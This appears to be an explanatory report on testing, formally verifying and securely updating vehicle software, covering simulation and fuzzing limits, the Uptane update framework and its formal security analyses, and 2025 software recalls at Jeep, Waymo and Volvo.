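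A fuzzer can also raise false alarms if its definition of a failure is wrong. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports 11 failures in software that controls drones, three of which were false alarms because the researchers' description of correct behaviour left out some legitimate ways to change flight mode.

### Simulated traffic

In scenario simulation, the complete driving software controls a virtual vehicle. Each scenario sets the map, the route, the weather and the other road users, and automatic checks look for collisions, red-light violations, lane departures and vehicles that get stuck. Researchers often generate scenarios by fuzzing. The checks record the outcome of a run but not its cause. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bug2Scenario* that two collisions may arise from different interactions with other road users, so two runs with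 the same recorded outcome may have exposed different faults.

Tests can also produce far more failures than different problems. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a new test generator produced 53 collisions with Apollo, but only 14 were distinct. An older tool produced 30, of which 4 were distinct.

Some failures come from the simulator. *Text2Scenario* (2025) tested Apollo and Autoware in 368 scenarios. Apollo ran out of time in 49 and Autoware in 19. The researchers suspected that Apollo's timeouts occurred because the software connecting it to the simulator can lose its connection. Sorokin and colleagues tested lane-keeping assistance for human drivers in three simulators. Only 47% of the failures they found by searching in one simulator also occurred in the others. Searching in several simulators at once raised this to 70%.

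A pass in simulation is also uncertain. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports 30 new Apollo collisions in variations of scenarios that had produced no failure. The choice of scenarios can also change which driving system has more collisions. In *Text2Scenario*, Apollo had 23 collisions and Autoware had 11. In the lane-change tests of *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Apollo had none and Autoware had 8, but Apollo's software failed in about a quarter of its tests. Simulation is good at finding faults, but its scores apply only to the scenarios tested.

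### Tests on the real computer

Software that runs well on a powerful desktop computer may be too slow on the one in the car. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real ECU to equipment that imitates the rest of the vehicle. The equipment sends the ECU sensor signals and network messages, reads its commands and calculates how the simulated car would move. Such a test could have reproduced GM's braking fault, but only if engineers had combined light braking, a sharp turn and a bump.

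Engineers can also run an ECU's software in an emulator, a program that imitates the chip. This is cheaper but less accurate. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzing tools that test such software, describes crashes that cannot happen on the real device. Many occur because the emulator sends interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its current task) at random moments. The paper keeps these false alarms in its results and labels them, because they can reveal assumptions that might fail on different hardware. This could help a manufacturer that plans to change its chips.

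### How many miles without a failure are enough

Road tests avoid most of these problems, because the sensors, the weather and the other drivers are real. But serious failures are rare, so a test fleet may drive a long way without having one.

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run this good would happen only 5% of the time:

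(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 test drives without a failure, for example, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, applies this reasoning to fatal crashes. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the inputs as a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a confidence level of 95%. Each mile is one trial, so the cars would have to drive 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

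Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the system's death rate is probably no higher than that of human drivers. A system as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Testing for less serious events takes far fewer miles. Michigan drivers crash about once every 330,000 miles, so a million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a system crashes no more often than they do.

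The formula does not work for tests that search for failures. A fuzzer may try many almost identical scenarios, which are not independent, and it does not pick scenarios in proportion to how often they occur on the road. Road miles can also give misleading results if the test cars drive mostly in good weather but the service will also run in the rain.

In a mailing-list exchange, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini points out that the calculation also requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, which approaches the RAND distance, but it regularly releases new versions of its software. If a new version has driven one million miles without a death and the earlier miles are not counted, the upper bound on its death rate is 3 per million miles, about 275 times the human rate.

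Miles driven with the old version still provide some evidence about the new one, because most of the behaviour probably carries over. How much depends on what changed. If engineers corrected one speed limit on a map, they can list the roads it affects, but retraining an end-to-end network could change its behaviour anywhere. Engineers can recover some of the lost evidence by running both versions in the same simulations, and a staged rollout adds real miles while few vehicles have the new version.

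Past failures make especially useful tests, but a variation of one may no longer test the same fault. In one example from Cao and colleagues, Autoware had collided with another road user in its path. A language model given only the fact that the failure was a collision created a variation in which Autoware ran a red light instead. Giving the model the cause of the failure helped, but the share of variations that fully preserved the cause rose by 6.7 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance.

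### What a proof about code covers

Testing can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. An input of just eight bytes has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a fuzzer trying a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to get through them. Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to cover all of them at once. A proof has three ingredients:

- The model is a mathematical description of the program and the machine it runs on.
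- The property is the statement to prove, such as "the steering command that comes out is always between −30 and 30".
- The assumptions are what the proof takes for granted about everything else.

An attempt to prove this property for the steering code fails because the incoming command may be NaN ("not a number"). The engineer can correct the code or add an assumption that the command is never NaN. Either allows a valid proof, but a proof that relies on the assumption does not apply if the car's planning software sends NaN, for example after dividing zero by zero.

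Proofs of this kind used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The project started from 239 existing fuzz tests, and the property to prove for each was that the program would finish normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of a proof checker called Rocq verified them, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

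The proofs from Anthropic's AI-assisted formal verification run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Such bugs matter for vehicles because driving systems also depend on outside libraries. Cheng and colleagues found that Apollo and Autoware inherit weaknesses from theirs.

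The proofs do not rule out wrong answers, because a library or steering code that returns one without crashing still satisfies the property. They also do not cover functions that the fuzz tests never call. The model describes a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with simplified Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory, whereas a driving system runs many tasks at once and has to finish them on time. A proof that a program eventually finishes does not show that a brake command will meet a deadline of, say, a tenth of a second.

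AI agents have also written proofs for software that is closer to driving software. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that wrote both the specifications and the proofs for three existing programs. They proved more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Researchers have also used formal methods to analyse protocols for vehicle updates and V2X certificate requests.

As proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right property to prove becomes the harder part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification. If an AI system writes the specification by reading the code, it may mistake a bug for intended behaviour and then prove that the program behaves that way.

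### Can anyone specify what a pedestrian looks like?

The problem is worse for learned perception. Proving that a network detects every pedestrian in view would require a mathematical definition of which possible images contain a pedestrian, including people in costumes, behind umbrellas or half hidden by a van. Engineers train a network because nobody can write that definition. Training data cannot replace it, since, as Sorokin and colleagues note, the data cannot cover every scenario. Engineers can prove narrower properties, such as that slightly brightening one particular image will not change the result, but these cover only tiny variations of images they already have.

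The usual reply is that the network's mistakes are acceptable if something simpler can stop the vehicle from acting on them. A runtime monitor, which is software that checks the system while it drives, can for example reject any trajectory on which the car could not stop within the distance its sensors show to be clear. At 40 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 12.5 metres to stop. If only 10 metres are clear, the monitor triggers braking. This rule is short enough to specify and prove. Waymo's onboard trajectory checks are a commercial example, though they are partly AI.

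A monitor that accepts only steering commands between −30 and 30 would stop NaN, but one that rejects commands above 30 or below −30 would let it through, just as the original code did. An overly cautious monitor can also cause a rear-end crash by making the vehicle brake suddenly for no reason.

A more serious weakness is that the monitor needs to know which part of the road is clear. If it gets this from the same network that missed a pedestrian, it will approve a trajectory that hits them. A separate sensor helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the first. If each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. In thick smoke, which blocks both cameras and lidar, both may miss nearly everyone.

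Companies therefore also limit where and when their vehicles drive. Waymo, for example, kept its cars off faster roads where flooding was likely. Such limits work well for hazards that a company can map or forecast. But a fire can start on any street, so the vehicle has to detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for, which again depends on perception. The case for relying on monitors and limits is convincing for hazards that a simple, independent sensor can measure, such as a solid object close ahead, but much weaker for hazards that the vehicle has to interpret, such as an unusual arrangement of cones.

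## How an update is signed, delivered and installed

Tests and proofs apply only to the software version that engineers examined. The update process has to install exactly that version on the right computers in the right vehicles, even though the file passes through several companies' servers, a mobile network and the car's internal network. Manufacturers design this process themselves, within the rules of UN Regulation No. 156 and the standard ISO 24089.

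### One update from build to restart

Suppose a supplier has corrected a fault in the software of a brake ECU, so that release 8 will replace release 7. A typical update goes through these steps:

1. A build server turns the source code into an image, the file that the ECU will run. It also writes a build record, which lists the source version, tools and outside libraries it used, along with the hash of the image.
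2. The supplier signs a short description of the image that includes its size and hash. The manufacturer tests the image with the car's other software and adds its own signature.
3. The manufacturer's server looks up which vehicles have this brake ECU and which software their other ECUs run. It then selects the vehicles that should get release 8.
4. Each selected vehicle downloads the signed description and the image.
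5. The vehicle checks the signatures, computes the hash of the image and compares it with the signed one.
6. Once the vehicle is parked, the ECU writes the image to its permanent memory.
7. The ECU restarts and runs release 8.
8. The ECU signs a report of its new version, which the vehicle passes on to the manufacturer's server.

### Protected keys, secure boot and a spare copy

An ECU needs the manufacturer's public key to check updates and a secret key of its own to sign reports. The public key doesn't need to be secret, but an attacker who replaced it could make the ECU accept forged updates. Manufacturers can prevent this by writing the key, or its hash, permanently into the chip. The ECU's own key is safest in a hardware security module, a separate circuit that signs data itself and never passes the key to the main processor. An attacker who takes over the main processor can still request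 signatures from the module, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

Secure boot uses the permanent public key every time the ECU starts. The processor first runs a small program from read-only memory. This program checks the bootloader's signature and runs the bootloader only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then checks the brake software in the same way. The update check happens only once, but secure boot also detects software that someone changed later, for example through the diagnostic port. It does not detect changes that an attacker makes to a running program in working memory, although a restart removes them.

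Larger ECUs often have room for two complete copies of their software, in separate partitions of memory. While release 7 runs from partition A, the ECU writes release 8 to partition B, then switches to B at the next restart. If the power fails during writing, A is still intact. If release 8 does not start or fails its self-tests, the bootloader goes back to release 7.

Small ECUs may lack the space to store a download alongside their current software. Under the standard published by Uptane, an open framework for securing vehicle updates, such an ECU overwrites its current software with the download and checks the complete image afterwards. A damaged download could therefore leave the ECU without working software, so the standard recommends, but does not require, that it first store a backup elsewhere in the car.

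The spare copy creates a security problem because release 7 still has a valid signature. If release 8 closed a security hole, an attacker would want to restore release 7. An ECU can prevent this by keeping a counter that only goes up and refusing any release with a lower number. But an ECU that raises the counter to 8 as soon as it installs release 8 cannot return to release 7 if release 8 fails to start. A common solution is to raise the counter only after the new release has started and passed its tests. If the manufacturer later wants to restore the old code, it can publish it again as release 9.

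### Uptane's two repositories and four roles

Uptane divides the authority to sign updates so that an attacker has to compromise at least two parts of the system.

The image repository holds the images and signed descriptions of them. People control it and change it fairly rarely, so its most important keys can stay on computers with no network connection. The Director repository decides which images each vehicle should install, using a database of every vehicle and its ECUs. It has to sign new instructions whenever a vehicle asks for updates, so it runs automatically and its keys have to be online, where they are easier to steal.

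Each repository has four roles, with separate keys. A role is a person or machine that signs one type of file.

| Role | What it signs | What the file is for |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The valid public keys for all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Replacing or withdrawing keys |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each image; in the Director's case, also the ECU that should install it | Detecting altered images |
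| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the repository's current targets files | Detecting files from different releases mixed together |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest snapshot file | Showing whether anything is new |

Every file also has its own version number and an expiry date.

The number of signatures a role needs is its threshold. If three people each hold a key for the image repository's targets role and the threshold is two, a thief needs two keys. If each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least two are stolen is about 0.03%. The advantage disappears if all three keys are on the same server, because one break-in would expose them all. A threshold of two out of three also lets the manufacturer keep signing updates if one key holder accidentally loses a key.

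The root role lets a manufacturer recover from the theft of signing keys. A new root file needs enough signatures from the old root keys and enough from the new ones. A vehicle that has been offline for months downloads each root file it missed, in order, so it can follow the changes from the keys it has to the current ones.

Manufacturers can also let a supplier sign the software for its own products. For example, the image repository's targets role can delegate the signing of brake images to the brake supplier, but only for certain filenames and hardware. It can also require both the supplier and a separate testing team to sign the same description. The Director cannot delegate its signing authority. Delegation is likely to matter more in software-defined vehicles, which Sghaier and colleagues describe as designed to run ECU software from many outside companies.

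### Full and partial verification, and a stolen key

In each vehicle, one ECU, the Primary, downloads updates and passes them to the other ECUs, called Secondaries. A Primary must carry out full verification. It gets the current time from a secure source and then checks the Director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files, in that order. For each file it checks the signatures, the version number and the expiry date. If the Director has listed new software, the Primary checks the same four files from the image repository. The two repositories must give the same filename, size and hash for each image. The Primary then downloads the image and checks it against that hash.

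Some Secondaries have too little memory or computing power for full verification. The standard lets them use partial verification, which checks only the time and the Director's targets file. An ECU that does only partial verification cannot securely detect that the manufacturer has replaced the Director's targets key.

Suppose an attacker steals that key and signs an instruction for the brake ECU to install release 8 with the hash 5E21, which belongs to a malicious image. The image repository lists release 8 with the hash 9C04, so the Primary finds the mismatch and rejects the update. To remove the mismatch, the attacker would need a false entry in the image repository, which takes two more keys if the threshold is two. Stealing only one of the image repository's keys would also fail, because the false entry would have one signature too few and the Director would not tell any vehicle to install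 the image.

A brake ECU that uses partial verification is less safe because it never checks the image repository's files itself. An attacker who has only the Director's key still cannot install a malicious image on it. An attacker who can also send messages on the car's internal network can, because the image can then reach the ECU without going through the Primary's checks.

### Old, withheld and incompatible updates

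Signed hashes expose altered software, but an attacker can also cause harm with genuine files. To prevent rollback to an older version, an ECU rejects any signed file with a lower version number than the one it already has. Images can also have a release counter, which must match in the two repositories, so an attacker who controls only the Director can't relabel an old image as new. This counter is recommended but not mandatory.

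Withholding updates is harder to prevent. If an attacker keeps sending a vehicle the same old but correctly signed files, the vehicle should notice when they expire, provided it knows the time. NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Uptane V.2.0.0* (2022) describes two related gaps that version 2.0 of the Uptane standard closed. ECUs must now monitor download speed, because an attacker could otherwise slow a download almost to a stop without triggering a timeout. When the Director has nothing to install, its signed file must now name the vehicle, so that an attacker can't record a "no updates" answer for one car and send it to another. Uptane can't deliver an update over a jammed connection and can only help the vehicle and the manufacturer notice that something is wrong.

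Some images are genuine and current but do not work together, such as new brake software that needs a message the old steering software never sends. The Director must account for such dependencies when it chooses images. The signed description should also list the ECU models an image fits, so a compromised Director cannot send steering software to a brake ECU. An attacker on the internal network could still let the brake update through and block the matching steering update. Each ECU can check its own image, but that check does not reveal whether the others have installed theirs.

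### What ECUs report back, and how large the reports get

The Director needs a record of what each vehicle is running to choose compatible software. Each ECU therefore produces a version report with its serial number, the name, size and hash of its current image, the latest time it could verify and any sign of an attack. The report also includes a counter or random number that changes with each update cycle, so that the Director can detect an old report. The ECU signs the report, and the Primary bundles the reports from all the ECUs, adds the vehicle's identity and signs the bundle.

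The Director compares the bundle with its database. If an ECU is missing or a signature does not match, the Director should refuse the request. Some ECUs sign with a symmetric key, so the server needs the same secret key to check the signature. Anyone who stole these keys from the server could forge reports from every ECU that uses them. Uptane therefore recommends keeping the keys on a separate key server that can only check reports and encrypt images for a given ECU.

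The bundle grows with the number of ECUs. Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues (2026), in *zk-ScalHard*, measured it with Uptane's reference implementation. For a car with 100 ECUs, the bundle was 98.6 kilobytes, and the server needed about 15 seconds to check it. If a million such cars reported once a day, the manufacturer would receive almost 100 gigabytes a day and need about 180 processors running around the clock to check the bundles.

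The proposed zk-ScalHard scheme uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a vehicle prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. The controller for each zone of the car combines the evidence from its electronic control units (ECUs) into one proof. The central computer combines the proofs from four zones into a single 809-byte proof, which the server checks in 2.1 seconds. Neither the proof size nor the checking time grows with the number of ECUs. The ECUs derive their secret keys when needed from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, and keep them in working memory for 4.2 seconds rather than storing them permanently.

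The gain in speed is probably overstated. Fifteen seconds for 100 reports is about 0.15 seconds each, yet an ordinary processor can check thousands of signatures in a second. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from the reference implementation, which Uptane had marked as obsolete in version 2.1.0 (*Changelog*, 2023). The standard also allows a vehicle to send only the parts of its bundle that have changed. Privacy and the absence of stored keys would be stronger reasons for most manufacturers to consider zk-ScalHard, though they would have to weigh these benefits against the extra complexity of the proofs.

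### What formal analyses of Uptane found

Uptane has so many files, checks and optional features that readers of the standard can easily miss a dangerous combination. Several groups have therefore searched mathematical models of Uptane for attacks. Their work covers connected vehicles in general and does not examine any particular robotaxi's update system.

In *A formal framework for security testing of automotive over-the-air update systems*, Kirk, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) modelled a server, a Primary and a Secondary, with an attacker who controls the wireless network between server and car. The attacker can read, change, block or forge messages, or keep sending the currently installed update. The researchers used a checking tool to find sequences of events that break the security rules, then turned these into real attacks on a test bench running Uptane software. They also removed some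 defences from the model, such as expiry-date checks, to produce tests for implementations that lack them.

*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that Uptane's defences worked against the attacks in its model, but that an attacker could freeze a vehicle on old software or forge messages when an implementation left out certain checks. The model covers only one update cycle, so it cannot find attacks that combine several steps over a longer time. It also gives the attacker no access to the car's internal network.

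Boureanu (2024), in *Formally Verifying the Security and Privacy of an Adopted Standard for Software-Update*, analysed version 2.0 of Uptane with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs and attacks in security protocols. The modelled attackers could also compromise a Primary, a Secondary or a single repository. According to Hagen and colleagues, Boureanu found several flaws and reported them to the Uptane Alliance. The analysis needed servers with 400 gigabytes of memory, and some proofs took more than 20 hours or never finished.

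In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) sped up their analysis by dividing it between two tools, Tamarin and Kind 2. Tamarin determined which messages an attacker could forge and which they could only record and resend. Kind 2 then searched for sequences of update steps in which such messages break a security rule. The researchers kept the search manageable by merging the nine steps of a verification cycle into one, after proving that this would neither hide an attack nor create a false one. On an ordinary laptop, Kind 2 took an average of about eight minutes to prove that a rule held and two and a half minutes to find an attack.

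The analysis tested eight security rules, such as "an ECU never accepts an older image", against nine sets of attacker abilities. It focused on Secondaries that use partial verification, the weakest kind that Uptane allows. It determined whether an attack exists in 69 of the 72 combinations and left three unfinished, although a later passage in the paper gives the number of unfinished cases as six.

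Lorch and colleagues rediscovered five known weaknesses and found six new ones, all of which the standards body acknowledged. The known ones involve forged version reports and incompatible software. Three of the new ones appear to be familiar attacks that need a less powerful attacker than previously thought. For example, an earlier analysis assumed that an attacker needed keys from both repositories to install malicious software, but with partial verification, the Director's keys and access to the car's internal network are enough.

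| New weakness | What the attacker needs | Situation in version 2.1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending old version reports again (two forms) | Control of network connections | Addressed |
| Freezing an ECU on old software | Control of the connections outside the car | The standard does not clearly require an ECU to stop if it cannot get the current time |
| Restoring old software when two optional protections are missing | Control of network connections | Both protections are still optional |
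| Restoring old software despite release counters | The Director's keys and control of the internal network | Possible with partial verification, which the standard still allows |
| Installing malicious software | The Director's keys and control of the internal network | Possible with partial verification, which the standard still allows |

Even the fix for the first two is only partly mandatory. Reports must now include a value that changes each time, but the standard only recommends that the Director check whether it has seen the value before. Version 2.1.0 also made checking the time in a report a recommendation instead of a requirement.

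The freezing attack works because an ECU cannot check whether files have expired without the correct time. If an attacker blocks the messages that carry the time, the ECU may keep using the last time it verified, when the old files were still valid. Lorch and colleagues found that Uptane's deployment guide gives conflicting advice on whether the ECU should then stop or continue. Stopping would not deliver the new software, but it would make the ECU report an error instead of appearing up to date. Uptane describes its guidelines as "advice, not gospel", so even consistent advice in the guide would not settle the matter.

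Uptane still lists version 2.1.0 of its standard, from June 2023, as the latest release. A manufacturer can make the recommended counters and checks mandatory in its own vehicles without waiting for the next version. It can also use full verification for ECUs that affect safety, such as those controlling the brakes and steering.

### UniSUF and the question of whether an update ends

Hagen and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, analysed another design, the Unified Software Update Framework (UniSUF). A server bundles the instructions for an update into a package that works for only one vehicle. The vehicle then fetches the software from a separate repository and installs it following those instructions.

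The researchers divided the process into smaller protocols and modelled them in ProVerif, a tool similar to Tamarin. They showed that, in the model, the attacker cannot learn the secret keys, alter the software unnoticed or return a vehicle to an earlier version. The proofs hold for any number of update sessions, whereas the study by Kirk and colleagues was limited to a single cycle.

Liveness, the goal that the update process eventually ends in either success or an error, has weaker support. The paper's abstract lists it among the verified properties, but a later section explains that the researchers argued for it from the design and did not prove it mechanically. The model also assumes that an attacker can delay messages only for a limited time, so it does not cover permanent jamming of the connection. Even a complete proof of liveness would not guarantee that a vehicle gets its update,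 because a process that ends in an error also satisfies the goal.

### What the proofs take for granted

All these models assume that the cryptography is unbreakable, so an attacker can use a stolen key but can't forge a signature without one. UniSUF also assumes that the vehicle has the correct root certificate and that it was installed securely. Uptane assumes that an attacker may take over one of its two repositories, but not both. This is reasonable only if the repositories are really separate. If one administrator account can sign for both, an attacker needs to take over only that account.

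A proof about the design also gives little assurance about a program that leaves out part of it. Lorch and colleagues found no complete, freely available implementation of Uptane to test. The version in Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source system used by several large car makers, omitted parts of the verification process. Some researchers have therefore analysed the code itself. Hagen and colleagues describe a 2021 project in which Mukherjee and colleagues ran an Uptane client in a protected area of a small computer's processor and verified security properties of its code. That approach still assumes that the protected area and the server are secure.

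Finally, the proofs assume that the signed software is harmless. Uptane's standard explicitly excludes malicious code inside a trusted package and break-ins at the build server. If an intruder changes the brake software before the supplier signs it, both repositories will list the same hash and every check in the vehicle will succeed. In *Scudo*, Moore, Sirish and Delong (2022) proposed adding checks of the build process to Uptane, and the Uptane community has accepted the proposal as an optional addition. Servers would do most of the checking and send the vehicle signed evidence of it. This could expose an image that does not match its approved source code, but not a fault in the approved source code itself.

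## How a correctly signed update can break a vehicle

Signature checks show who approved an update, but not how the software will behave on the road. In 2025, an update made some Jeeps lose drive power while moving, Waymo's robotaxis began passing stopped school buses after a software change, and faulty brake software left some Volvos unable to brake on long descents. Only the Waymo case involves an ADS, since the Jeeps and Volvos were hybrid and electric cars with human drivers. None of the three manufacturers attributed its fault to an attacker.

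### A telematics update that cut the drive power

Jeep sent an over-the-air update to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids on Friday, October 10, 2025. The update was meant to patch the telematics system, according to The Drive's *Jeep Wrangler 4xe owners still waiting for answers* (2025). Soon after, some owners lost power while driving and others were stranded. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* adds that the problems emerged over a weekend and at least a few dealers did not know the update was the cause.

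FCA US, which makes Jeeps, described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). After the update, incomplete communication between the telematics unit and the hybrid controller could make the controller reset. If it reset on the road, the car could lose drive power without warning.

Engineers call this kind of link a hidden dependency, meaning that one component relies on another in a way that the people changing the second component do not know about or do not test. The Autopian's *Jeep recalls 24238 Wranglers after bricking them with an OTA update* explains that the two units are connected to support features such as starting the car from a phone app. The new telematics software might have passed every test run on it alone, because the failure occurred in a different computer. The hybrid controller may also have been flawed, since a unit that helps drive the wheels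 should tolerate an incomplete message from one that handles phone features. FCA US did not give enough detail to determine which of the two was at fault.

By October 14, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints and its Canadian counterpart seven. FCA US had 111 customer-assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records from the same five days, though some of these may concern the same cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. It opened its investigation on October 14, the day NHTSA called, and decided two days later that the cars had a safety defect. It used its update records to identify the 24,238 vehicles in the US recall.

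FCA US first dealt with the loss of power by changing a "backend policy", which appears to be a rule on its servers. Such a change can take effect without a dealer visit. The company also told dealers, in its *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), to stop selling the affected cars until they were repaired. *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update*, a copy of NHTSA's data from May 20, 2026, still lists the permanent remedy as under development seven months after the recall. In an undated notice, *Vehicle Health Report*, FCA US asks owners to schedule a free repair with a dealer. This suggests that a permanent remedy now exists, but the notice does not describe it.

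### A new forecast that triggered an old rule

Waymo's ADS has features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a change elsewhere in the software made these features dangerous. A release in August 2025 introduced a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

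| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Broad deployment of that release |
| September 22 | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix, a repair outside the normal release schedule |
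| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |

This was a regression, even though nobody had changed the rule about priority vehicles. The new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average than the old one. To find the fault before release, engineers would have had to test the complete driving software at a stopped school bus and check that the car kept waiting. The hotfix now ranks staying still for a school bus above getting out of another vehicle's way.

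Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and linked no collisions to it. Its monitoring had detected the September 22 event, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series.

### School-bus violations after the repair

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses that record illegal passes. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated November 20, reports 19 violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year. Five came after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the hotfix because the cars involved may still have had the old software. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the 19 violations ran only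 until November 14, three days before the last vehicles received the hotfix.

That can't explain the later violations. *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (Community Impact, 2025) reports that Waymo received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin on December 1. Early that month, the company tested two cars for four hours in a district parking lot around seven school buses from different manufacturers. More violations followed, bringing the total to 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). Five violations in about eight weeks is roughly 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before the hotfix. Schools were closed for part of that time, so the true improvement was smaller, but the hotfix probably helped.

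At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals", and the agent wrongly answered no. The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

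The hotfix was meant to keep the ADS from driving on because of its own mistaken conclusion, but in this case a remote agent made the mistake. The ADS can reject remote advice, but it has little basis for doing so when it requested the advice because its own assessment was uncertain. One remedy would be to require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, though the car would then wait longer.

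Signs of more than one cause appeared even before the hotfix. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the regression, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. The violations continued after January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB added a March 25 incident to its investigation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

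In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The weekly rate could still have fallen, because the regression had been on the road for only about two months before the repair and the period afterwards was much longer. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), though that period includes the summer holidays.

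Waymo also argues that its cars now behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Ekbatani reports that human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year in the Austin district. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the comparison requires the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked for that number, and for the software version involved in each incident, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The answers would show much more about the repair than a count of violations can.

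Waymo's construction-zone repair, like its school-bus repair, may have been incomplete. In November 2026, five months after the construction-zone repair, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because some had entered closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

### Brake software and replaced parts at Volvo

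A software fault in some Volvo cars could cause a complete loss of braking. Some of Volvo's plug-in hybrids have a driving mode that slows the car with the electric motor when the driver lifts off the accelerator, and its electric cars have a similar mode called one-pedal drive. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), Volvo explains that an incorrect software change could stop brake pressure from building after a car in one of these modes had coasted downhill for at least 90 seconds without the driver touching the brake pedal. NHTSA puts the time at 100 seconds. The driver would get no warning until the pedal failed to work.

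A test would miss the fault if the car coasted for only one minute, or if the driver occasionally tapped the brake on a long descent. Volvo received its first report on May 13, 2025, but did not reproduce the fault until June 11. It alerted owners the next day and launched a recall with a software repair on June 16. By then it knew of three crashes, none with injuries. Dashcam footage described by the news site CarScoops shows one Volvo speeding up on a mountain road and hitting an embankment.

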